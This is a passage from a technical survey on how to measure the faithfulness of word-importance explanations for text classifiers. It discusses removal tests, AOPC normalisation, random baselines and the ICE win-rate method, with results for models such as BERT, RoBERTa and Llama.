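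The two measures can disagree. In the "not bad" example, where the full text gets 0.8, removing the top word "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7. But "not" alone gets only 0.4, so sufficiency is also 0.4, which is poor, because the prediction depends on both words. Redundant words such as "brilliant" and "gripping" have the opposite effect, since removing just one gives a comprehensiveness of at most 0.03.

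Both measures also depend on how many words the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. This is the AOPC, or area over the perturbation curve. For comprehensiveness it is

AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] · Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without the top words at step k) ]

where f is the probability of the predicted label and k runs from 0 to K. In the twelve-word review, the top 10, 20 and 50% are one, two and six words. If removing them lowers the probability by 0.23, 0.49 and 0.54, the plain average is 0.42. If the sum also includes a step 0 at which nothing is removed, the average falls to 0.32. Papers differ in such details and in their choice of percentages, so their AOPC figures may not be comparable even for the same model. Comparing different models requires a further adjustment for scale, which the next section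 covers.

A raw score is also hard to interpret without a random baseline. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) gave BERT's tokens random importance scores and measured a comprehensiveness of 0.202 on SST-2 and 0.039 on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic. A comprehensiveness of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance on SST-2 but about five times chance on AG News.

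DeYoung and colleagues included a baseline of random scores, averaged over ten runs. On film reviews, random scores had an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. On e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583 and random scores had 0.487. Lower sufficiency is better, so random words preserved the prediction better than the words with the most attention.

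### The unnatural-input problem

The main objection to these tests is that, like leave-one-out, they rely on unnatural texts. If the probability falls for "Slow start, but the acting is and the ending is", the cause may be the odd wording rather than the loss of evidence the classifier relied on.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal attribute this argument to Hooker and colleagues and find it too weak. They point out that for a single trained classifier, there is no doubt that removing the words caused the drop.

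Hase and colleagues themselves object that the classifier's output on such texts may not reflect what it learned from data. They imagine training BERT to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The output therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and so does any importance score computed from it. They call such scores "socially misaligned" because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

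This seems like the better objection, but how much it matters depends on what the user wants to know. Deleting words gives a correct answer about what this particular classifier would output for a shortened text, but may not give one about what the classifier learned about film reviews.

Hase and colleagues also have evidence that the problem is large. They searched for the word sets with the best sufficiency on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI. An ordinary BERT was 1.65 percentage points more confident on the best sets than on the full text. After they trained BERT on texts with missing words, it was 14.16 points less confident on the best sets than on the full text. The ordinary model had apparently been overconfident on fragments, which made its predictions look easier to explain than they were.

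### Changing the removal operator

One response is to look for a removal operator that disturbs the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five operators on BERT and RoBERTa, using SNLI and SST-2. They removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of tokens with each operator and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the removed tokens were the same, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to how unnatural the resulting input was for the model.

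The best operators were replacing a token with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to it. Deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than the best operator for RoBERTa on SST-2, and replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse for BERT on the same dataset. Averaging the predictions over replacement words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse, although this operator should produce the most natural text. Its lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the text was less natural, because a natural replacement can also be evidence for another label.

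The best way to delete or replace words when testing an encoder can be useless for a decoder. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention scores for GPT-2 on SST-2 by counting how often the top-scored words beat random words. The top-scored words won 59.8% of the time when the test deleted tokens, but only 12.9% when it replaced them with an "unknown" symbol. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking gives degenerate outputs in such models. Encoders like BERT are pretrained with mask tokens, but GPT-2 is not.

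Instead of removing the top-scored tokens, Yin and colleagues add a small amount of noise to their embeddings, choosing the noise to do as much damage as possible, and measure how much it takes to change the label. They call this amount *sensitivity*, and a lower value means a better attribution. On SST-2 with BERT, leave-one-out did better than gradient length on comprehensiveness (0.498 against 0.371) but worse on sensitivity (0.655 against 0.546).

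This reversal is not very surprising, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes and so should do well on a test that makes small changes. Leave-one-out should do well on a removal test for the same reason, and if the test removes only one word, in the same way that leave-one-out does, no method can beat leave-one-out. A method's lead on one test may therefore only show that the method resembles the test.

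### Training on damaged texts

Another response is to retrain the classifier on damaged texts, so that the texts used in the test resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR, which removes the top-scored words from the training data before retraining. If the retrained classifier is less accurate, the removed words mattered.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity* that removing the highlighted words and retraining the classifier, as ROAR does, can reveal the label. Suppose an attribution method always highlights the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones. The retrained classifier can then learn the label from the position of the gap. ROAR also requires training a new model for each attribution method, and none of these is the model the user wanted to explain.

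Removing random words in training avoids the leak. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between methods of removing words nearly disappeared.

The faithfulness scores also changed. Comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points for LIME on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, and rose from 34.0 to 43.2 for integrated gradients on SNLI. The models with and without this training are different, so some of the change may reflect real differences in what they rely on. Even so, comprehensiveness clearly depends on more than the quality of the attribution.

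To compute F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the classifier on texts with up to a fraction β of their tokens randomly masked. They then remove a random portion of the top-scored tokens, but never more than β of the whole text, and measure the fall in accuracy. A parallel test removes low-scored tokens. For a 200-token review with β at 10%, the limit is 20 tokens, so if the attribution highlights 50 tokens and the tester wants to remove half, the test removes 20 instead of 25.

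Zheng and colleagues also tested the faithfulness measures themselves. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's scores, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. Ordinary removal tests sometimes ranked completely random attributions above ones that matched the known answer. The check assumes that the original method was reasonably faithful, since adding noise to a bad attribution doesn't necessarily make it worse.

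Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity describes the fine-tuned copy and not the classifier in use. For an auditor this is a serious limitation.

One solution is to fine-tune the classifier itself on masked texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts are intact and the other half have a random share of their tokens masked, from 0 to 100%. Even masked language models need this step, because their pretraining usually masks only 12 or 15% of tokens, and heavily masked test texts would otherwise differ too much from the texts they were trained on.

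Their test has three parts:

1. Mask the top-scored tokens, for example 10% of the text.
2. Recompute the scores on the masked text and mask the next 10%, continuing until nothing is left. Recomputing matters because "gripping" may become important only once "brilliant" is gone.
3. At each step, compare performance with that under random masking, and run a statistical check for texts that look unfamiliar to the model.

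An attribution is faithful if masking the words it ranks as important lowers performance more than masking random words. The statistical check can detect unfamiliar texts but cannot prove that a text is familiar. Across 16 datasets, methods that work by masking were generally more faithful than gradient methods, though here again the method resembles the test, which also masks words. The approach also requires control over the fine-tuning, so it is of little use for auditing someone else's classifier.

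### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reduces faithfulness to two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance. If the scores imply that masking "superb" will lower the label's logit by 1.2 and the logit falls by 1.1, the error is 0.1, and this must be within the tolerance. *Validity* means that the model's training covered inputs changed in this way. Ordinary removal tests usually fail on validity because they use zero vectors, random tokens or masks that the model was not trained to handle.

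An attribution can correctly predict the effects of some changes to the text but not others. For "not bad", the leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either word but not of deleting both, while the Shapley values are right only for the joint deletion. Calling either set of scores faithful is therefore incomplete without naming the changes it is supposed to predict. The definition accounts for this by making faithfulness relative to a model, a family of changes and a tolerance.

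Madsen, Ismail and colleagues work at Guide Labs, and their paper presents the company's own model, Steerling-8B. The model is pretrained to reconstruct masked text, which is meant to make masking valid by design. The two conditions are useful whether or not the model meets them, but most organisations already have a classifier that was not trained this way.

### Equalising the amount of text removed

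Even with a good removal operator, a comparison between methods is unfair if the test removes more text for one method than for another. Huang and Chan found this problem in Zhao and Shan's Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which are softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero, rather than keeping a fixed number of top words. A token with a score of 0.8 is therefore kept in 80% of the random draws. Soft-NC instead removes that token with probability 0.8.

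Both measures then compare the model's probabilities for the next token, p, with those after the change, p′, using the Hellinger distance:

H = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√p − √p′)² ]

If H₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the measures are

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_kept) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_removed / H₀

where H_kept is the distance when high-scored tokens tend to stay and H_removed is the distance when they tend to go. Higher is better for both.

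The problem with Soft-NS is that a method that gives words higher scores overall keeps more of them. On IMDB film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Of the eight methods compared, only Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words, beat random scores.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method scores three words 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first would keep 1.26 words on average and the second 1.8. With π at 0.6, the first method gets α = 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the two methods tie. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting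 curve.

Random scores were still hard to beat after the correction. On SST-2, random scores had a better corrected Soft-NC than every real method for one of the two main models, and than every method except Grad-ELLM for the other. Huang and Chan found that methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the methods ranked the top words badly or the models needed more context to do the task. The corrected measures still set embeddings to zero, which was one of the worse operators in Hase and colleagues' comparison, although that comparison used encoders.

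### ICE: comparing each text with random word sets

ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) combines two of the ideas above. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty compare the top-scored words with random sets of equal size, then repeat the test with a second removal operator. They present the random baselines as new, but DeYoung and colleagues had already reported averages for random scores. ICE adds a separate test for each text.

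The test keeps the top-scored words and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [ s(kept words) − s(empty text) ] / [ s(full text) − s(empty text) ]

Here s is the prediction score. For a prompted model, the "empty text" is the instruction without a review. ICE is a sufficiency test, so it doesn't measure what happens when the top words are missing.

In one example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The attribution method selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the deletion operator, which removes all the other words, the score is 0.72, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The other operator, retrieval infill, replaces the other words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that reveal a label. The resulting text, "gorgeous a seductive an", scores 0.61, so the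 retention is 0.39.

Basu and Chakraborty then draw 50 random word sets. The *win rate* is the share of these sets that the attribution's words beat. In the example, it is 92% under deletion and 68% under infill. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate below 50% "anti-faithful", 50 to 55% near-random, 55 to 60% weakly faithful and above 60% faithful. They label the 68% "weakly faithful", although it counts as faithful on their own scale.

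Win rates can be too low on short texts. A five-word text has only ten possible pairs of words, so about five of the 50 random draws would match the pair chosen by the attribution. ICE counts these ties as losses, which caps the win rate at around 90% and pushes a random attribution below 50%. The bias is negligible for longer texts, and counting each tie as half a win would remove it.

### What ICE found

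Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. They used 500 texts per task, scored the tokens with either attention or gradients, and kept the top 20%. The table gives the win rates for attention, with deletion first and infill second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
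| LFM2, 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

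The same method can do very well on one model and badly on another. On IMDB, attention's win rate under deletion ranged from 44.0% for GPT-2 to 94.9% for Qwen. On e-SNLI, the win rate for gradients varied even more, from 29.5% for GPT-2 to 97.2% for Llama 3.1.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of seven models, four tasks and two methods had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. In some texts, the gradient method scored an opening "a" highest, above the adjectives. But nine of the 18 win rates were within five percentage points of 50%, which is about the margin of error that Basu and Chakraborty report for other combinations, so the evidence that the attribution was worse than random is strong for only about half of the 18.

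The choice of operator mattered a lot in a few cases. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill, while the gradient's barely moved, from 83.7% to 83.4%. This was by far the largest gap for attention, and the operators differed by less than ten points in 24 of the 28 attention comparisons. In five of the 28, however, switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% line that separates "near-random" from "weakly faithful". Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating a disagreement as uncertainty, which seems sensible because nobody can predict where the large gaps will occur.

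They also argue that agreement between operators is strong evidence of faithfulness, but their support for this is weak. They check four texts in which the gradient chose an uninformative word and both operators gave a win rate of 0%. But their examples of "genuinely faithful" attributions seem to be combinations chosen for their high win rates, which would make the argument circular. Infill doesn't produce natural text either, as "gorgeous a seductive an" shows, so both operators could be misleading at once.

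### Limits of the ICE results

GPT-2 is a poor test case because it could hardly do most of the tasks. With the standard prompt, it labelled 52% of the SST-2 texts correctly, 42% of IMDB and 31% of e-SNLI, which has three labels. A low win rate for such a model is weak evidence of whether attention is a good method. Changing only the prompt's wording also moved GPT-2's attention win rate on SST-2 from 72.7% to 43.4%, a larger shift than nearly all the gaps between operators.

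Basu and Chakraborty also tested six other languages, and at least one of their results is inconsistent. They report a win rate of 15.8% for GPT-2's attention on French reviews, but their separate check of how many tokens to keep gives 49.0% for what appears to be the same setting. The first figure would make attention severely misleading and the second would make it no better than chance, so neither is strong evidence until someone explains the difference.

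The significance tests are also weak. A text's p-value is (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51, so a 92% win rate gives (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. When testing hundreds of texts, Basu and Chakraborty also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among the significant results. For BERT they used 100 random sets, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/101. With 500 texts and their threshold of 0.10, at least 50 texts must reach that minimum before any can count as significant. They found no significant texts in 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset, but this may reflect too few random sets rather than unfaithful explanations. Average win rates over many texts don't have this problem.

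The study also tests only two scoring methods on the large models, and neither is LIME or Shapley values. It averages attention over all layers and heads, which could hide a useful layer. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, partly because the test uses 50 random sets and so needs about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement. Infill can leave clues to the label in the text. The filter did not block topic words in AG News, though a check of 490 examples found no significant difference between contaminated and clean texts.

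Basu and Chakraborty separately compare ICE with raw comprehensiveness on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They remove whole sentences of reasoning, so the results are not evidence about word scores. The two approaches reached different verdicts in 44% of the 120 combinations of model, task and measure. In 92% of those disagreements, the raw score was favourable but ICE was not, because removing random steps did similar damage. The verdicts depend on the pass mark of 0.5 that Basu and Chakraborty chose for the raw score.

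### Planting a word that decides the label

A tester can avoid some of these problems by training a classifier for which the correct explanation is known. Suppose the tester adds the meaningless word "zorble" to some of the training reviews and labels all of those reviews positive. If the classifier then rates almost any review containing "zorble" as positive, however negative the rest is, the word decides the label, and a faithful attribution should rank it first.

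The check with hostile reviews is essential because, if the classifier ignored the planted word, a faithful attribution would give that word a low score, and the tester would wrongly count the low score as a failure.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar describe two versions of this idea. Arras and colleagues built an entirely artificial task with known explanations. Bastings and colleagues planted misleading patterns in real datasets and concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. This finding limits the value of their test, because a method that finds the planted word in one classifier may fail on the classifier someone uses in practice.

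A planted word is also easy for an explanation method to find, because it affects the prediction on its own. The methods in the previous section disagreed about "not bad" because the two words interact. Leave-one-out and Shapley values would probably both rank "zorble" first, so the test can reveal a bad method but can't show which of two decent ones to trust on harder texts. Later sections report studies that use planted words to compare models.

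### Comparing the scores with human highlights

Researchers can also compare an attribution with the words people mark as evidence. A common measure, intersection over union, divides the number of words that both the attribution and the person chose by the number that either chose. If the attribution picks "superb", "moving" and "ending", and a reader marks "superb", "moving" and "acting", the result is 2/4, or 0.5. For continuous scores, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the marked words have higher scores.

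These are measures of plausibility, and they can rank methods differently from a removal test. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention matched the human highlights better than LIME did, with an area of 0.417 compared with 0.280, but LIME did better on the removal test, with the higher comprehensiveness reported above.

Basu and Chakraborty correlated each text's win rate with its overlap with human highlights for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI. All six correlations, for attention and gradients on each model, were between -0.04 and 0.04. The researchers estimate that around 400 texts per model gave them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker relationship could still exist.

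The result covers only one dataset, and a model that labels e-SNLI at chance level, as GPT-2 does, is unlikely to depend on the words that people mark. Win rates from 50 random sets are also noisy for a single text, which would weaken any correlation. But even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only about 2% of the variation in win rates, so human highlights would be a poor substitute for a faithfulness test.

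## How to compare faithfulness between two models

Someone who replaces a BERT classifier with a RoBERTa one cannot reliably tell which model's explanations are more faithful by comparing AOPC scores, even with the same attribution method and removal test. AOPC depends on how a model combines words as well as on how good the attribution is.

### Perfect explanations with different scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses toy models with known correct explanations to demonstrate the problem. Two of these models add up fixed weights for four words. The even model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the lopsided model has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1.0 when all four words are present, and each word's weight is its correct score.

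Edin and colleagues remove one word at a time until none is left, then average the drops in the model's output, each measured from the original output. For comprehensiveness, they start with the highest-scored word. The drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the even model, an average of 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the lopsided model, an average of 0.90. For sufficiency, they start with the lowest-scored word, so a smaller average is better. The even model averages 0.50 and the lopsided model 0.35. The lopsided model does better on both measures, although neither explanation could be improved.

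Interactions between words have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues' "OR" model outputs 0.7 if at least one of the first two words is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of the other two is. Their "AND" model adds the same amounts only when both words of a pair are present. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking can reach is 0.60 for the OR model and 0.925 for the AND model. Words in the OR model are redundant, like "brilliant" and "gripping" in the earlier example, so removing any one word from the full input doesn't change the output.

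Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models. One is Hase and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, of classifiers trained with and without damaged texts. The changes in comprehensiveness they measured may partly reflect changes in the scores each model could reach.

### Normalised AOPC

The proposed correction rescales each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could reach, for that model and that text:

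NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose model A has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 on a review, and its limits are 0.10 and 0.35. Model B has 0.40, with limits of 0.20 and 0.80. Model B looks better on the raw scores, but the normalised scores reverse the order:

- Model A: (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.80
- Model B: (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.33

Model A's attribution is close to the best possible ranking for model A, while model B's is far from the best for model B. The version above matches the paper's algorithm. The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative.

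Finding the limits is the hard part. Edin and colleagues' exact method tries every ordering of the words, and a 12-word text has 479,001,600 orderings. A better-organised search would need only 4,096 runs of the classifier for that text, because the classifier's output depends on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. But a 30-word text would still take more than a billion runs.

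For longer texts they use beam search. At each step it extends each partial ordering by every remaining word, runs the classifier on the results and keeps only the B most promising. Finding both limits takes about B·N² runs for N tokens. To choose B, the tester starts at 1 and doubles it until the limits stop changing. Beam search can miss the best ordering, so the range it finds may be too narrow but is never too wide. As a result, a very good attribution may look slightly better than it is.

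A beam size of 5 was enough on most datasets. With BERT, this took about one minute for a 100-token text on an A100 graphics processor and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. AG News needed a beam size of 1,000, so a 37-token article takes about as much computation as a 512-token review. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG News matter only in combination, but they did not test this.

They argue that larger models remain feasible because computing time grows in proportion to model size. This seems optimistic for the decoders that many organisations now use. At that rate, one 100-token text would take more than an hour with an 8-billion-parameter model and about ten hours with a 70-billion-parameter one. The tester can at least reuse the limits for every attribution method tested on the same model and texts.

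### Which rankings changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each trained on Yelp reviews, IMDB, SST-2, AG News or SNLI. They used eight attribution methods, including attention, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They removed words by masking them or, for GPT-2, by replacing them with its end-of-text token.

On 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 tokens, for which the limits could be computed exactly, the highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for this RoBERTa but poor for this BERT.

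They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts. A value of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means half the pairs reversed order.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
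| IMDB | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.83 |

According to the abstract, normalisation can "radically change" AOPC results. That is fair for comprehensiveness on AG News, where more than a third of the model pairs swapped places, and for sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2. But on the three sentiment datasets, the comprehensiveness ranking of models barely changed. The effect was larger on the short Yelp reviews. With DecompX, a method that traces contributions through every layer, one model led another by 0.61 to 0.51 before normalisation and trailed it by 0.69 to 0.84 afterwards.

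The ranking of attribution methods within one model changed much less. This is expected because the formula applies the same limits to every method on a given text, so their order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts. Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one classifier can usually skip the normalisation.

Some models still had low scores after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues hypothesise that this RoBERTa violates assumptions that most attribution methods share, such as independence between words.

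### Normalised scores still need a random baseline

Normalisation fixes the two ends of the scale but not the score of a random ordering. That score averages 0.50 for the even and lopsided models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalised score of 0.50 is therefore better than chance on the OR model and worse than chance on the AND model. A tester comparing two real classifiers should report the normalised score of random orderings for each, as DeYoung and colleagues did for raw scores.

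Normalised scores are also unreliable when the limits are close together. If the limits for a text are 0.02 and 0.04, a change of 0.005 in the AOPC moves the normalised score by 0.25. A few such texts can distort an average, so it helps to count them.

### Models respond differently to masking

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, warned against treating a higher score on a masking test as a sign that one model is more interpretable than another. They took BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets from a public benchmark and scored the tokens in each text with integrated gradients. They then replaced the tokens with an "unknown word" token, highest-scored first, until the predicted label changed. Their measure, fidelity, is one minus the average share of tokens masked by that point. A text whose label never changes counts as zero, even if the attribution is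 good.

The table gives the results in percent, with BERT first and RoBERTa second. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight.

| Dataset | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
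| Climate change tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

The two models are about equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity (30.4%) is more than twice RoBERTa's (11.8%). Nearly all of this gap comes from the texts whose label never changed. These make up 86% of RoBERTa's texts and each counts as zero, so its fidelity could not have exceeded 14%. Among the texts whose label did change, RoBERTa's average fidelity is 84% (11.8 / 14) and BERT's is 33% (30.4 / 91), which means that RoBERTa's label changed after about 16% of the tokens were masked, compared with 67% for BERT.

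A likely explanation is that the models treat heavily masked comments differently. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, and as Crothers and colleagues point out, removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa mostly kept its original label, while BERT eventually changed its label on most texts, which counted in favour of BERT's explanations. The two averages also cover different sets of texts, so the 84% doesn't show that RoBERTa's explanations are better either.

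Even for one model, masking more words doesn't always lower the probability further. Crothers and colleagues give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rated 99.1% positive. Masking the three top-scored words lowered the probability to 71.7%, but masking everything except "words" brought it back up to 94.8%.

### Evidence that masked texts are unusual

To see why models behave this way, Crothers and colleagues examined the embeddings of masked texts. They averaged the token vectors in each encoder's second-to-last layer to get one vector per text, then compared the masked texts with the centre of the original dataset. As they masked more tokens, the texts moved further from that centre and their vectors became more alike. In a two-dimensional projection of SST-2, where texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved them well outside the region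 of the originals.

RoBERTa's vectors for the Wikipedia comments shifted less than BERT's, and Crothers and colleagues suggest that this may be why its labels so rarely changed. They show that masked texts have unusual vectors and that labels change unpredictably, but not that the unusual vectors cause the label changes. Projections to two dimensions can also distort distances. Still, the finding fits with Hase and colleagues' result that BERT was overconfident on fragments until they trained it on fragments.

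### Masking as an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack is a small edit that changes a model's label without changing the correct one. Crothers and colleagues describe a news story about a "recall vote" in Venezuela that BERT correctly labelled as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election", a standard attack, changed the label to business news. Masking "vote", a step in a faithfulness test, had the same effect. When removing a word does not change the correct label, a model should keep its label, but the faithfulness test gives it a low score for doing so.

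Earlier work had suggested that training on adversarial examples makes models more interpretable, because their faithfulness scores rise. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models this way and found no consistent pattern in the scores. On ordinary texts, BERT's fidelity on Civil Comments rose from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the attack used in training. On SST-2, it was 49.1% before this training and between 45.4% and 49.9% after. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" rather than faithfulness.

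### How far normalisation answers these objections

Normalised AOPC partly solves the problem. It uses probabilities instead of label changes, so a text whose label never changes doesn't automatically count as zero. A model also no longer scores higher merely because masking can lower its probabilities a lot, since that raises the upper limit too. But if masking hardly changes the probability, the limits are close together and the normalised score is noisy.

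Normalising the score does not correct for the unusual texts that masking creates, because the limits come from the same masked inputs as the score. The search for the upper limit is a kind of adversarial attack, since it looks for the order of masks that lowers the probability fastest. A normalised score of 1 means that the attribution found that order, but the probability could have fallen either because the model lost its evidence or because the input was strange.

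Edin and colleagues recommend always normalising scores when comparing models, while Crothers and colleagues recommend avoiding comparisons that depend on models responding consistently to masked text. These recommendations are compatible. Normalised scores are reasonable evidence when both models were trained on texts with missing words, as in the methods described in the previous section. Without that training, a difference in scores could still come from how the models handle masks.

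### How much two copies of one model disagree

A comparison between two models also needs a noise floor, which is the difference that would appear between two copies of the same model. Zafar and colleagues provide one for the top-scored words. They trained four encoders on four datasets, twice for each of the 16 combinations, from different random starting values. The first section described one of these combinations, BERT on SST-2. The two copies agreed on the label for 88 to 98% of texts, and the researchers compared attributions only on those texts.

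They also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which kept the encoder but had random values in place of the trained layers above it. The table gives the average overlap (intersection over union) between the top quarter of tokens in each pair. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68% | 69% |
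| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 65% means the two copies share roughly four in five of their top tokens. For gradient length, the overlap with an untrained classifier was just as high, so its top words seem to depend mostly on the pretrained encoder and very little on what the classification layers learned. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the trained classifiers from the untrained ones.

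The same study found that attributions for untrained models often passed a removal test. For the untrained BERT on SST-2, the label changed after masking an average of 26% of the text in KernelSHAP order, compared with 49% in random order. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, which seems too harsh, because a classifier with random upper layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find them. But a good removal score is not evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

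Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, found much more disagreement between copies. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder with 110 million parameters, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The random seed controlled the starting values of the classification layers, the order of the training texts and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. They selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, between 95.0 and 95.7%. Differences this small were not statistically significant on their 1,000 test articles.

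They explained two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation and correlated the word scores from different models. Identical explanations would give a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones 0. The average correlation was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. In one example, the explanations for two models mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a third highlighted political actors such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne".

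For contrast, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives, verbs and quotation marks. Training always reaches the same solution, so the explanations were identical every time, but accuracy was only 88.9%. The explanations may still be incomplete, because two of the features, average word length and variety of vocabulary, describe the whole article and can't be assigned to individual words. The model's weights would also change if it were trained on different articles.

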